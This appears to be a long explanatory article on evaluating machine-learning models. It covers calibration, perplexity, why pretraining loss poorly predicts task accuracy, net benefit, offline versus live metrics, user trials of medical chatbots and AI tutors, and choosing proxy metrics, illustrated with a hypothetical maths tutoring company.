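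The researchers also tested a five-layer network designed in 1998, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy. In their experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider, and as developers used less weight decay, which discourages large parameters. The researchers did not claim to have established the cause.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by a single number, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out examples. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. Multiplying model B's scores by ten was equivalent to temperature scaling with a badly chosen number, 0.1.

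Later work weakened the idea that accurate networks tend to be overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newer families were highly accurate and well calibrated, and they remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, although they were better calibrated on altered images, such as blurred photographs. The study covered only image classifiers, so a company with a chat tutor would need to check its own model's calibration.

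One practical approach is to choose a model by its error rate and then correct its probabilities. In a theoretical analysis of simple classifiers, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found that this approach gave the best test error, with a calibration error of around 0.1%.

The loss can also change sharply without an unusual change in accuracy. *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* describes a toy experiment with 512 artificial training images in ten classes. The test loss improved noticeably later than the training loss, as if the network had first memorised its examples and then suddenly learned the general pattern. Accuracy showed little or no such delay.

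### Next-word loss and perplexity

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its pretraining loss is again cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. Developers often report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the mean loss. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens.

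Perplexities are comparable only if the models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with a mean loss of 2.4, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a mean loss of 3.0. Their perplexities are 11 and 20. But the total loss is 600 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well. Researchers who compare such models use bits per byte, which divides the total loss, converted to bits, by the length of the text in bytes. In this example, it is 0.87 for both models.

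Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text such as web pages. It falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation, and they can forecast it from small experiments. People use a chat tutor for other tasks, such as answering science questions or solving maths problems, so developers would like to know how well a given loss predicts scores on those tasks.

### How a smooth loss becomes an uneven score

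In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps between loss and accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They used five model families and 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Scoring starts from the log probability that the model gives to the right answer. The scoring program converts this to a probability and divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. The model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability.

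At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options, and fell further when they used accuracy.

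Accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose more training raises a model's probability for the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises its probability for a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The loss on the right answer falls, but the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast accuracy, a team would also have to forecast how the probability of each wrong option changes.

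In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often loss predicts scores well, using results from Gadre and colleagues, who had tested language models of different sizes on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

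The 39% comes from one set of experiments, and the same task can behave differently in another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily in a second set of models. The two teams used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second set, but those models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

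The text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared to do so when they measured it on computer code.

### When loss is a good guide

Loss is most useful for comparing the accuracy of models trained on the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models from different points in training. The training text largely determined how loss on general text related to loss on test questions. Model size and training settings had little or no effect on this relationship, and even a very different architecture had only a small effect. Two models that learn from the same text and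 reach a similar loss should therefore do about equally well on the test questions.

However, this work counts a model as doing well when it assigns a high probability to the right answer, which is a measure of loss rather than accuracy. One of its models followed the expected curve on ARC Challenge without ever beating random guessing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots actual accuracy, averaged over five tasks, against loss in bits per byte. The results fall on a single curve across all the paper's model sizes and its methods for stretching a limited supply of text.

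In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to compare model designs with little compute, but limit the method to experiments with fixed training data. They found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. With only four combinations of settings per model size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Without a similar search, a team that compares two small models by loss may only learn which one it tuned better.

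*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case that task scores are predictable. The Apple team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and used smaller runs to forecast the largest models' scores on 12 benchmarks. Within this one training recipe, loss and accuracy were closely related. But forecasting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave an average relative error of 6–7%, because errors in the first step grew in the second. A formula that predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation was off by about 2%.

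Their result is consistent with the 39% because they kept the mix of training text and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. They also stopped before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. When they switched the training text to general web text, scores on code and maths fell to chance.

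Loss is a much less reliable guide to accuracy when the models being compared have different training histories. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard tests of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They then used several statistics besides loss to measure how well each model predicted the words of worked solutions written by stronger models. A combination of these statistics, fitted on other tests, gave a correlation of 0.81.

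Part of the reason is that developers continue to train models after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can substantially change task performance with no extra pretraining. The model with the lowest loss also isn't always the best one to fine-tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better after fine-tuning, but in three of the groups some did worse than others with a higher loss. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that more computation reliably lowered the loss of models trained on chemical data, but their results varied widely from task to task. It suggests testing candidate models on a small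 sample of the intended task.

Averaging the loss also discards information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the first fifth of a training run. The standard method, which fits a curve to the average loss, was off by 3.56 percentage points, even though it had the true future loss. Their own method, which used earlier accuracies and the separate probabilities of 256,000 words, was off by 1.99 points. When they replaced the separate probabilities with their average, the forecasts were worse than forecasts from earlier accuracies alone on eight of the ten benchmarks they list.

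The maths tutor has the same problem with averages. In a 60-word hint, the difference between coaching a pupil and giving away the answer may depend on two or three words, whose loss barely affects the mean. A model can also have a high loss on a human tutor's reply because it gives more probability to an equally good question worded differently. The company can use next-word loss to check that training is working, but it has to read or test the replies to find out whether they are good.

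Developers still have good reasons to watch the loss from day to day. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single task varies considerably from one saved copy of a model to the next, especially for small models, while bits per byte on the same tasks usually changes more smoothly. A team relying on a noisy accuracy score might pick a model that scored well by chance.

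### A checklist for reading a loss curve

- Plot training loss and test loss together, with test accuracy beside them. If the training loss falls while the test loss rises and accuracy drops, the model is overfitting, and the team should stop earlier or find more data. If accuracy holds or improves, overconfidence is the likelier cause, and temperature scaling may be enough.
- Check whether the data changed. If the company adds a new group of schools to its test set in March, the loss before and after March refers to different pupils. Running the old model on the new test set makes the two comparable.
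- Check whether the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed. If it did, compare bits per byte on the same passages.
- Work out the loss of a model that knows only the class balance. If 20% of pupils fall behind, giving every pupil a 20% chance yields a mean loss of 0.50, so a trained model with a loss of 0.48 has learned very little. In a school where 5% fall behind, the same kind of guess yields 0.20. The loss can therefore drop by more than half when the app moves to a school with fewer struggling pupils, even if the model knows nothing about any of them.
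- Check calibration before anyone acts on the probabilities. Take the test pupils to whom the model gave a chance of about 70% and count how many fell behind. If only half did, teachers shouldn't see the 70% until the team has corrected it. Repeat the check for each large group of pupils, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

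## Checking whether a more accurate model is more useful

Before the autumn term, the maths company has to choose between two new versions of its flagging model. It can quickly compare their test accuracies, but accuracy gives every error the same weight. Accuracy is also measured on stored records, so it doesn't reflect what teachers and pupils will do with the flags. The company can weight errors by how serious they are using a little arithmetic, but it has to watch some people using the model to find out how they will use it.

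### What errors cost

A flag is a true positive if the pupil goes on to fall behind, and a false positive if she would have been fine. A pupil who falls behind without a flag is a false negative.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pupils will fall behind. Model A flags 60 pupils, 50 of them correctly. Model B flags 250, 90 of them correctly. The table also includes two options that need no model.

| | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
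|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| False positives | 10 | 160 | 0 | 900 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 83% | 90% | 10% |
| Net benefit, if acting is worthwhile at a 10% risk | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is 11 percentage points more accurate than model B, which is less accurate than flagging nobody. But model A misses half the pupils who need help, while model B misses one in ten. With model B, the teacher has to look into 150 more false alarms. Which model is more useful depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes compared with the good done by finding a struggling pupil.

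Vickers and Elkin built this comparison into a single number, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of pupils and *t* is the threshold, the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. The last term converts false positives into the same units as true positives. Suppose that helping a pupil who would have fallen behind does an amount of good *g*, and that helping one who didn't need it does an amount of harm *c*. For a pupil with risk *p*, the expected good is *p* × *g* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *c*. The two are equal at the threshold, so *t* × *g* = (1 − *t*) × *c*, and therefore *c* ÷ *g* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

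If a teacher thinks it is worth meeting with ten pupils to find one who needs help, her threshold is 10%. A false alarm then does one ninth (0.1 ÷ 0.9) as much harm as a correct flag does good. Model A's net benefit is 0.050 − 0.010 ÷ 9 = 0.049, and model B's is 0.090 − 0.160 ÷ 9 = 0.072. For the 1,000 pupils, model A is therefore as useful as a list that correctly names 49 who need help and includes no false alarms, and model B is as useful as such a list of 72.

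The same formula shows that accuracy is a fair measure when the threshold is 50%. At that threshold, a false alarm does as much harm as a correct flag does good, and net benefit equals accuracy minus the share of pupils who will not fall behind. That share is the same for every model, so accuracy and net benefit rank the models identically. At other thresholds, the two rankings can differ.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which reviews 32 measures, calls accuracy improper for most of the thresholds that matter to doctors. An improper measure can give a model with wrong risk estimates a better score than one with correct estimates. Suppose 100 pupils each have a true risk of 20%, and the threshold is 10%. A model that correctly puts the risk at 20% flags them all, and 20 of the flags are correct, so its accuracy is 20%. A model that wrongly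 puts the risk at 5% flags nobody and has an accuracy of 80%. The same objection applies to F1, a popular score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of struggling pupils found. F1 is also higher for model A, which misses half the struggling pupils, than for model B (0.63 against 0.51).

### Choosing the threshold

The choice of threshold is a judgement about people's interests, and reasonable people will differ. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men whose blood test suggests they may have prostate cancer. A man with young children may want a biopsy at a low risk, because he cares most about catching a cancer early. An older man who dislikes invasive procedures may accept one only at a higher risk. They recommend calculating net benefit at every threshold in a reasonable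 range and plotting the results as a decision curve. In the example, a prediction model has the highest net benefit at every threshold from about 3% to 20%. Below that range, it is better to give everyone a biopsy.

If the maths app's two lists of flagged pupils stay the same at every threshold, model B has the higher net benefit below about 21%, and model A has the higher net benefit above it. A full decision curve would redraw each list at each threshold. If all the teachers would act at a risk between 5% and 15%, they don't have to agree on an exact figure, because model B is better throughout that range.

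The result could change if the company also considers harm to the pupils. A teacher who thinks only of her own time may settle on a 10% threshold. But a wrong flag may also damage a capable pupil's confidence, as the company anticipated in its goal statement. If parents and teachers consider that harm serious enough to raise the threshold to 25%, model A becomes the better choice, even though the models and test data are the same.

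The threshold also depends on how well the help works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Similarly, a school with an excellent maths tutor has reason to act at a lower predicted risk than a school that can offer only a worksheet.

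Some companies can calculate how much a model's errors cost them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value* imagines a bank that handles 100 million card payments a year, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs the bank $500, and each blocked honest payment $100. A model that never blocks a payment is 99.9% accurate but loses the bank $50 million a year, while a model that is 99.8% accurate saves $16 million by comparison. The figures fit a model that stops 65,000 of the 100,000 frauds, saving $32.5 million, and blocks 165,000 honest payments, costing $16.5 million. At these costs, blocking a payment is worthwhile when the risk of fraud is above one in six.

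The $100 is the bank's loss when an annoyed customer turns to another card. It does not include the harm to a customer whose only card fails at a petrol station at night. Net benefit can include that harm, but only if someone thinks to add it.

The formula also assumes that the teacher acts on every flag. If she has time for only 60 pupils, model B's list of 250 is too long, and the company should compare how many struggling pupils are among the 60 that each model ranks as highest risk.

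### Better offline scores at Booking.com and Indeed

The travel site Booking.com has compared offline improvements with live results across many models. Its data scientists Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez published lessons from about 150 models in 2019. The Morning Paper's *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) explains that the company estimates each model's value with a randomised trial that measures business results.

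Data Science Central's *Surprise* compares offline gains with live results for 23 models that were candidates for improvement. For models that classified users or trips, the offline measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Models that ranked items such as hotels scored higher the nearer they placed the right item to the top. The live result was the conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a booking. The correlation between the offline gain and the change in conversion was −0.1, so models with bigger offline gains did not tend to raise conversion more.

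That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 23 models. If each model contributes one data point, a standard approximation gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a weak positive relationship is possible. The models as a group were valuable, and machine learning projects tended to bring the company higher returns than its other successful projects. The finding therefore concerns further improvements to models in a mature product, and doesn't mean that Booking.com would do as well with bad models.

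Bernardi and his colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak link. In one case, the model had the wrong target. It was trained to attract clicks, and it learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. Users clicked, presumably to compare the hotels, but fewer of them booked because they had so many near-identical options. Very good predictions can also change customers' behaviour for the worse, because some find it unsettling when a site seems to know too much about them.

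Sometimes there is little left to gain. As models improve, the old and new versions agree about most users, and a new version can only affect the users on whom they disagree. Suppose two versions of the flagging model disagree about 5% of pupils, and the company needs 1,000 affected pupils to detect a benefit. It has to run both versions on 20,000 pupils to find them. If it averages the results over all pupils instead, the effect is 20 times smaller, so it needs about 400,000 pupils, 400 times the original 1,000. Booking.com therefore restricts such trials to cases in which the two models disagree.

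A more accurate model may also be slower. Booking.com slowed its site in an experiment and found that increasing response time by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A larger model could lose more bookings through delay than it gains through better predictions, and offline accuracy scores don't measure this delay.

The job site Indeed had a related problem. Some of its teams launched models based on model measures, and others based on product measures such as applications. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?* explains why the two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. For emails inviting people to apply for a job, the ranking was once optimized for positive responses to applications, while the product's goal was hires. Only some positive responses lead to a hire, so the target was wrong even though it sounded close to the goal.

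Indeed's system also combines several predictions into one score before it ranks jobs, so improving one prediction may hardly change what a job seeker sees. A model can improve on cases far from the cut-off, where the decision stays the same. It can also get better at recognising the most popular jobs without getting better at telling the rest apart, and popular jobs then crowd out others that would suit the person. Indeed bases these explanations on its experience and doesn't publish experiments that show how often each one occurs.

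The job site Indeed recommends launching a model because it improves a product measure, while checking that the model's own performance doesn't get worse. It is cautious about which product measure to use, since people may apply for more jobs because the site shows them better ones or because none of their earlier applications worked out. *The preoccupation with test error in applied machine learning* (Hall, 2016) goes further and proposes choosing models by how much money they make, which would at least detect a model that nobody uses.

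### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

The gap between a model's own score and its value to a user was very large in an experiment on medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two written scenarios describing a person with symptoms, along with some irrelevant details. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

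The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were current models when the researchers collected the data in 2024. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times those participants' odds of naming a relevant condition, but still named one less than half the time. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

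The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Accuracy fell partly because people didn't describe the case fully. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who didn't mention how bad the pain was, where it was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

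Participants were also hardly better than chance at picking out the chatbots' relevant suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Some of the chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

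The main cause here is that the test is a poor match for the work. A medical exam question already sets out the facts that matter, whereas a patient has to choose them and write them down alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

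Neither of two tests without human participants would have shown a developer how poorly people did with the models. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. The researchers also used a language model to play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people, and their results for each scenario had no relationship with the real participants' results on this task.

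The participants were healthy people reading about common conditions, so the experiment can't show how someone in real pain would behave. The models tested are also old now. OpenAI told The Star that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. This should help when users leave out symptoms, but they would still have to recognise the right suggestion among several. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too. Finding out would require another trial with users.

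Even experts may gain little from an accurate model. Bean and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI help didn't improve radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, and another in which it only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities are a better comparison for the maths app, and three randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. In the Sierra Leone trial, *Teaching with Gemini*, the tutor raised maths scores by 0.258 standard deviations (*p* = 0.029). If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates it to more than a year of typical progress and notes that stronger pupils gained most.

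The trial covered 12 schools, with 24 classrooms in each group, and the AEA RCT Registry records 1,637 pupils at the final test. Pupils in the same classroom share a teacher, so the 48 classrooms provide much less independent evidence than 1,637 unrelated pupils would. The true effect could therefore be a good deal smaller or larger than the estimate.

The figure is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone in the tutor classrooms with everyone in the others, whether or not they used the tutor. This is the right figure for a school deciding what to buy, because it includes the pupils who ignore the product. In Sierra Leone, where the tutor was part of scheduled lessons, uptake was 69%, higher than the researchers had expected.

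Oreopoulos and Low got a different result in Tennessee. Pupils who had Khan Academy with its AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of pupils who had Khan Academy alone, probably because they seldom used the tutor. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 standard deviations but only one pupil in ten uses it, the average rises by 0.03, which is too small for most trials to detect. A more accurate tutor would also do little for the average if so few pupils used it.

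*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university, across 30 instructors, and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. A plausible cause is that students changed their behaviour, perhaps by practising less on their own. The difference in grades can't confirm this by itself, because it would look the same if the tutor had taken time away from more useful study.

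The trials involved different ages, courses and countries, so they can't show which tutor is best. The trial in Sierra Leone, where use was scheduled and a teacher was in the room, found a gain. The trial in Tennessee, where use was optional, found almost no added effect. The comparison isn't proof, given the other differences between the trials, but it suggests the maths company should test how its tutor fits into lessons before it spends another year making the replies more accurate.

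### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is still worth measuring because a company can score hundreds of versions of a model overnight on the same stored examples, and anyone with those examples can repeat the comparison. A company can run fewer live tests because each one needs many users, and some of them will get a worse product during the test.

Offline scores can also predict live results very well. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models for Amazon's product search. For the live test, they merged both models' results into one list for each shopper and measured which model led to more purchases. This method, called interleaving, needs far fewer users than an A/B test. For the offline scores, they ran the models on about two million recent searches and calculated 36 measures.

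The best offline measures correctly predicted which model would do better in live tests in 97% of the 101 pairs with a clear difference. One of them was NDCG, which is higher when a model places relevant products near the top. A relevant product counts as 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, and the total is divided by the highest possible total for that search.

The 97% agreement depended on what counted as relevant. When relevance was based on products that shoppers had bought, NDCG for the top ten results agreed with the live test 97% of the time. When the researchers instead used an estimate of each product's chance of being bought, agreement fell to about 77% for the same models and searches. The offline test was then wrong about almost one pair in four, compared with about one in two for a coin toss.

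This helps explain why Amazon's results differ so much from Booking.com's. Amazon's best measures used stored purchases to predict live purchases, so the offline target and the live result were nearly the same. Amazon also asked only which of two models would win, while Booking.com's correlation concerned how large the gain would be. At Airbnb, where the offline target is a booking that the guest doesn't cancel, engineers have learned to regard an offline improvement of 0.3% as a promising sign of a significant rise in live bookings, according to *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023). Making the network 50% larger typically yields only 0.05–0.1%.

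The experience of Amazon and Airbnb suggests that a team can trust an offline score to predict sales after checking the score against enough live tests of similar changes.

Accuracy is also enough when all errors are about equally bad and nobody has to interpret the answer. If the maths app reads handwritten numbers from photographs of homework, mistaking a 1 for a 7 is about as bad as the reverse, and the app uses the result directly. The company can therefore choose the most accurate model that is fast enough. A new version whose answers differ from the old one's in only a few cases may not need its own trial either, provided someone checks those cases.

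Accuracy is a minimum requirement for a chat tutor. A tutor that gets fractions wrong will teach them wrongly, however well it fits into a lesson, so it makes sense to reject inaccurate versions before any child sees them. Once a version is accurate enough to pass, its accuracy score doesn't measure whether pupils will learn from it.

### A small user trial

A trial with a few hundred people can reveal many of these problems before launch. The steps below adapt the design used by Bean and colleagues to test whether a new version of the maths tutor helps pupils more than the current one.

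1. **Write down the decision and the result that would change it.** For example, the company will adopt the new tutor only if more pupils can solve a fraction problem unaided afterwards. Bean and colleagues registered their plan publicly before collecting data.
2. **Prepare realistic tasks and agree on the answers.** Two maths teachers could write the problems and a third could solve them without seeing the answers. The tasks should leave pupils to work out for themselves what to ask.
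3. **Recruit people who resemble the eventual users.** That means 12-year-olds who struggle with maths as well as those who enjoy it, with their parents' consent. Colleagues and simulated pupils are useful for finding bugs, but they are poor substitutes for the pupils themselves.
4. **Choose a fair comparison.** One group uses the new tutor and another the current one. A third group uses whatever pupils would otherwise turn to, such as a textbook or a friend. Without their control group, Bean and colleagues would not have known that people did better with ordinary searches.
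5. **Try it on a handful of pupils first.** Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots and rewrote their instructions as a result.
6. **Assign pupils at random, and recruit enough of them.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who solve the problem, the company needs about 175 pupils in each group. It needs more if it assigns whole classes, because classmates tend to have similar results.
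7. **Record what happens at each stage.** The company should test the tutor alone on the same problems, check whether useful help appeared in each conversation, and then have pupils solve a new problem without the tutor. It should also ask whether they feel more or less able to do maths on their own.
8. **Count everyone, including those who never opened the tutor.** Leaving them out would make an unpopular product look effective.
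9. **Read some of the conversations.** Thirty were enough for Bean and colleagues to find missing symptoms and contradictory advice that the totals did not explain.

The stage at which the results drop suggests what to fix. If few pupils open the tutor, the company should talk to teachers about where it belongs in a lesson. If the tutor solves the problems alone but seldom gives useful help in conversation, it is poorly suited to the way children ask questions. If the help is good but pupils can't solve the next problem unaided, they may be relying on the tutor to solve problems for them. If they succeed on the app's own questions but not on the teachers' problems, the company has been optimising the tutor for the wrong target.

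## Choosing a quick metric to stand in for a slow result

A trial with a few hundred pupils can settle one big decision, but the maths company may want to try dozens of smaller changes in a school year. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and a typical experiment ends long before the company can see the result it cares about. Companies therefore judge most changes by a proxy metric, a quick or cheap measure that stands in for a slow one.

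Researchers at these companies have developed a procedure for choosing a proxy. A team names the slow result, lists candidate metrics, tests them against past experiments, combines the best ones and repeats the tests as the product changes.

### Naming the target and listing candidates

The slow result is usually a north star metric, the long-term result a company most wants to improve. In Sigerson and colleagues' standard case, a platform changes its ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily active users six months later, but it has only seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits. In the maths company example, the north star is the share of pupils still active after six months.

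Candidate metrics for a tutoring app might include the number of practice days in the first week, the number of conversation turns with the tutor, the share of next questions that pupils answer correctly without help, and the share of pupils still active after one week. The last is an autosurrogate, the short-run version of the target. Long lists of candidates are normal. For example, *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) compared 69 candidates on one consumer platform, including 14 single metrics and 55 combinations.

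A team can compare candidate metrics by writing down how a rise in each would lead to a rise in the target. A pupil who solves the next question alone may feel she is making progress and come back. If she needs twelve turns to get a hint, she may be absorbed or fed up, so the team has less reason to expect that more turns will bring her back.

### Sensitivity and alignment

A proxy is sensitive if experiments of ordinary size often show a clear effect on it. It is aligned if, across experiments, the true effects on it track the true effects on the slow result it stands in for. Sensitivity and alignment often conflict. For example, almost any redesign changes the number of clicks, but much of that change is unrelated to whether people keep using the product.

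Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine sensitivity and alignment in one number:

proxy quality = alignment ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. Signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. Noise is the variance that random sampling adds to the measured effect in one experiment, and it is inversely proportional to the number of users. The table applies the formula to two candidate proxies for the maths app, using invented figures.

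| | Alignment | Noise ÷ signal with 1,000 pupils | Quality with 1,000 pupils | Quality with 10,000 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice days | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Next questions right without help | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. With 1,000 pupils, practice days are the better proxy, even though they are only half as well aligned with the slow result as the other metric. Above 2,000 pupils, the other metric is better because the test is large enough to detect effects on it.

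Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics chosen by experts. The most sensitive metric showed a clear effect in 37% of tests, but its proxy score was only 0.22 out of 1. This score rises when a metric's clear results agree with the long-term metric and falls when they contradict it. Another metric scored 0.61 but showed a clear effect in just 6% of tests. A weighted combination, with weights that changed with the size of each test, scored 0.67 and showed a clear effect in 18%.

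The quality of that combination was still only 0.30. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, as the researchers assume, the measured proxy effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability ½ + arcsin(quality) ÷ π, or about 60%. Many of the wrong signs would come from changes with almost no effect, where a mistake does little harm, but a team that treats every small rise in its proxy as progress would be wrong about 40% of the time.

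### Testing candidates on past experiments

A team can't observe the true effects of its experiments, so it has to judge from estimates how well a proxy aligns with the north star metric. The obvious method is to plot each past experiment as a point, with its measured effect on the proxy on one axis and on the north star on the other, then choose the proxy with the tightest relationship.

This method has a bias called correlated measurement error. By luck, one group in an experiment may contain more keen pupils than the other. Keen pupils practise more and also stay longer, so both measured effects rise together even if the two versions of the app are identical. Across many experiments,

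observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Sampling error can make a quick metric appear to move with a slow result across experiments when the true effects move in opposite directions. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks and conversions, such as purchases. People who click more may also buy more, so the errors in the two estimated effects are positively related, but a design that baits people into clicking can reduce purchases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true covariance between the effects is −1 and the errors add 3 when each group has 1,000 users. The team observes +2 and adopts clicks as its proxy. With 10,000 users per group, the errors add only 0.3 and the team observes −0.7, which has the right sign. Running more experiments with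 1,000 users per group would not help, because each has the same bias.

At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues plotted 96 comparisons between a new version and the existing one. When they cut each experiment to one million users, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that this kind of bias can make a bad proxy look better than a good one. The benefit of following a proxy depends only on the true effects, but the naive estimate of that benefit also rises with error shared by the two metrics.

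One remedy is to estimate the error shared by the proxy and north star estimates and subtract it, which reduced the typical bias at Netflix by about 63%. Another is to split the users of each past experiment into random halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the north star in the other. The halves contain different people, so their errors are unrelated.

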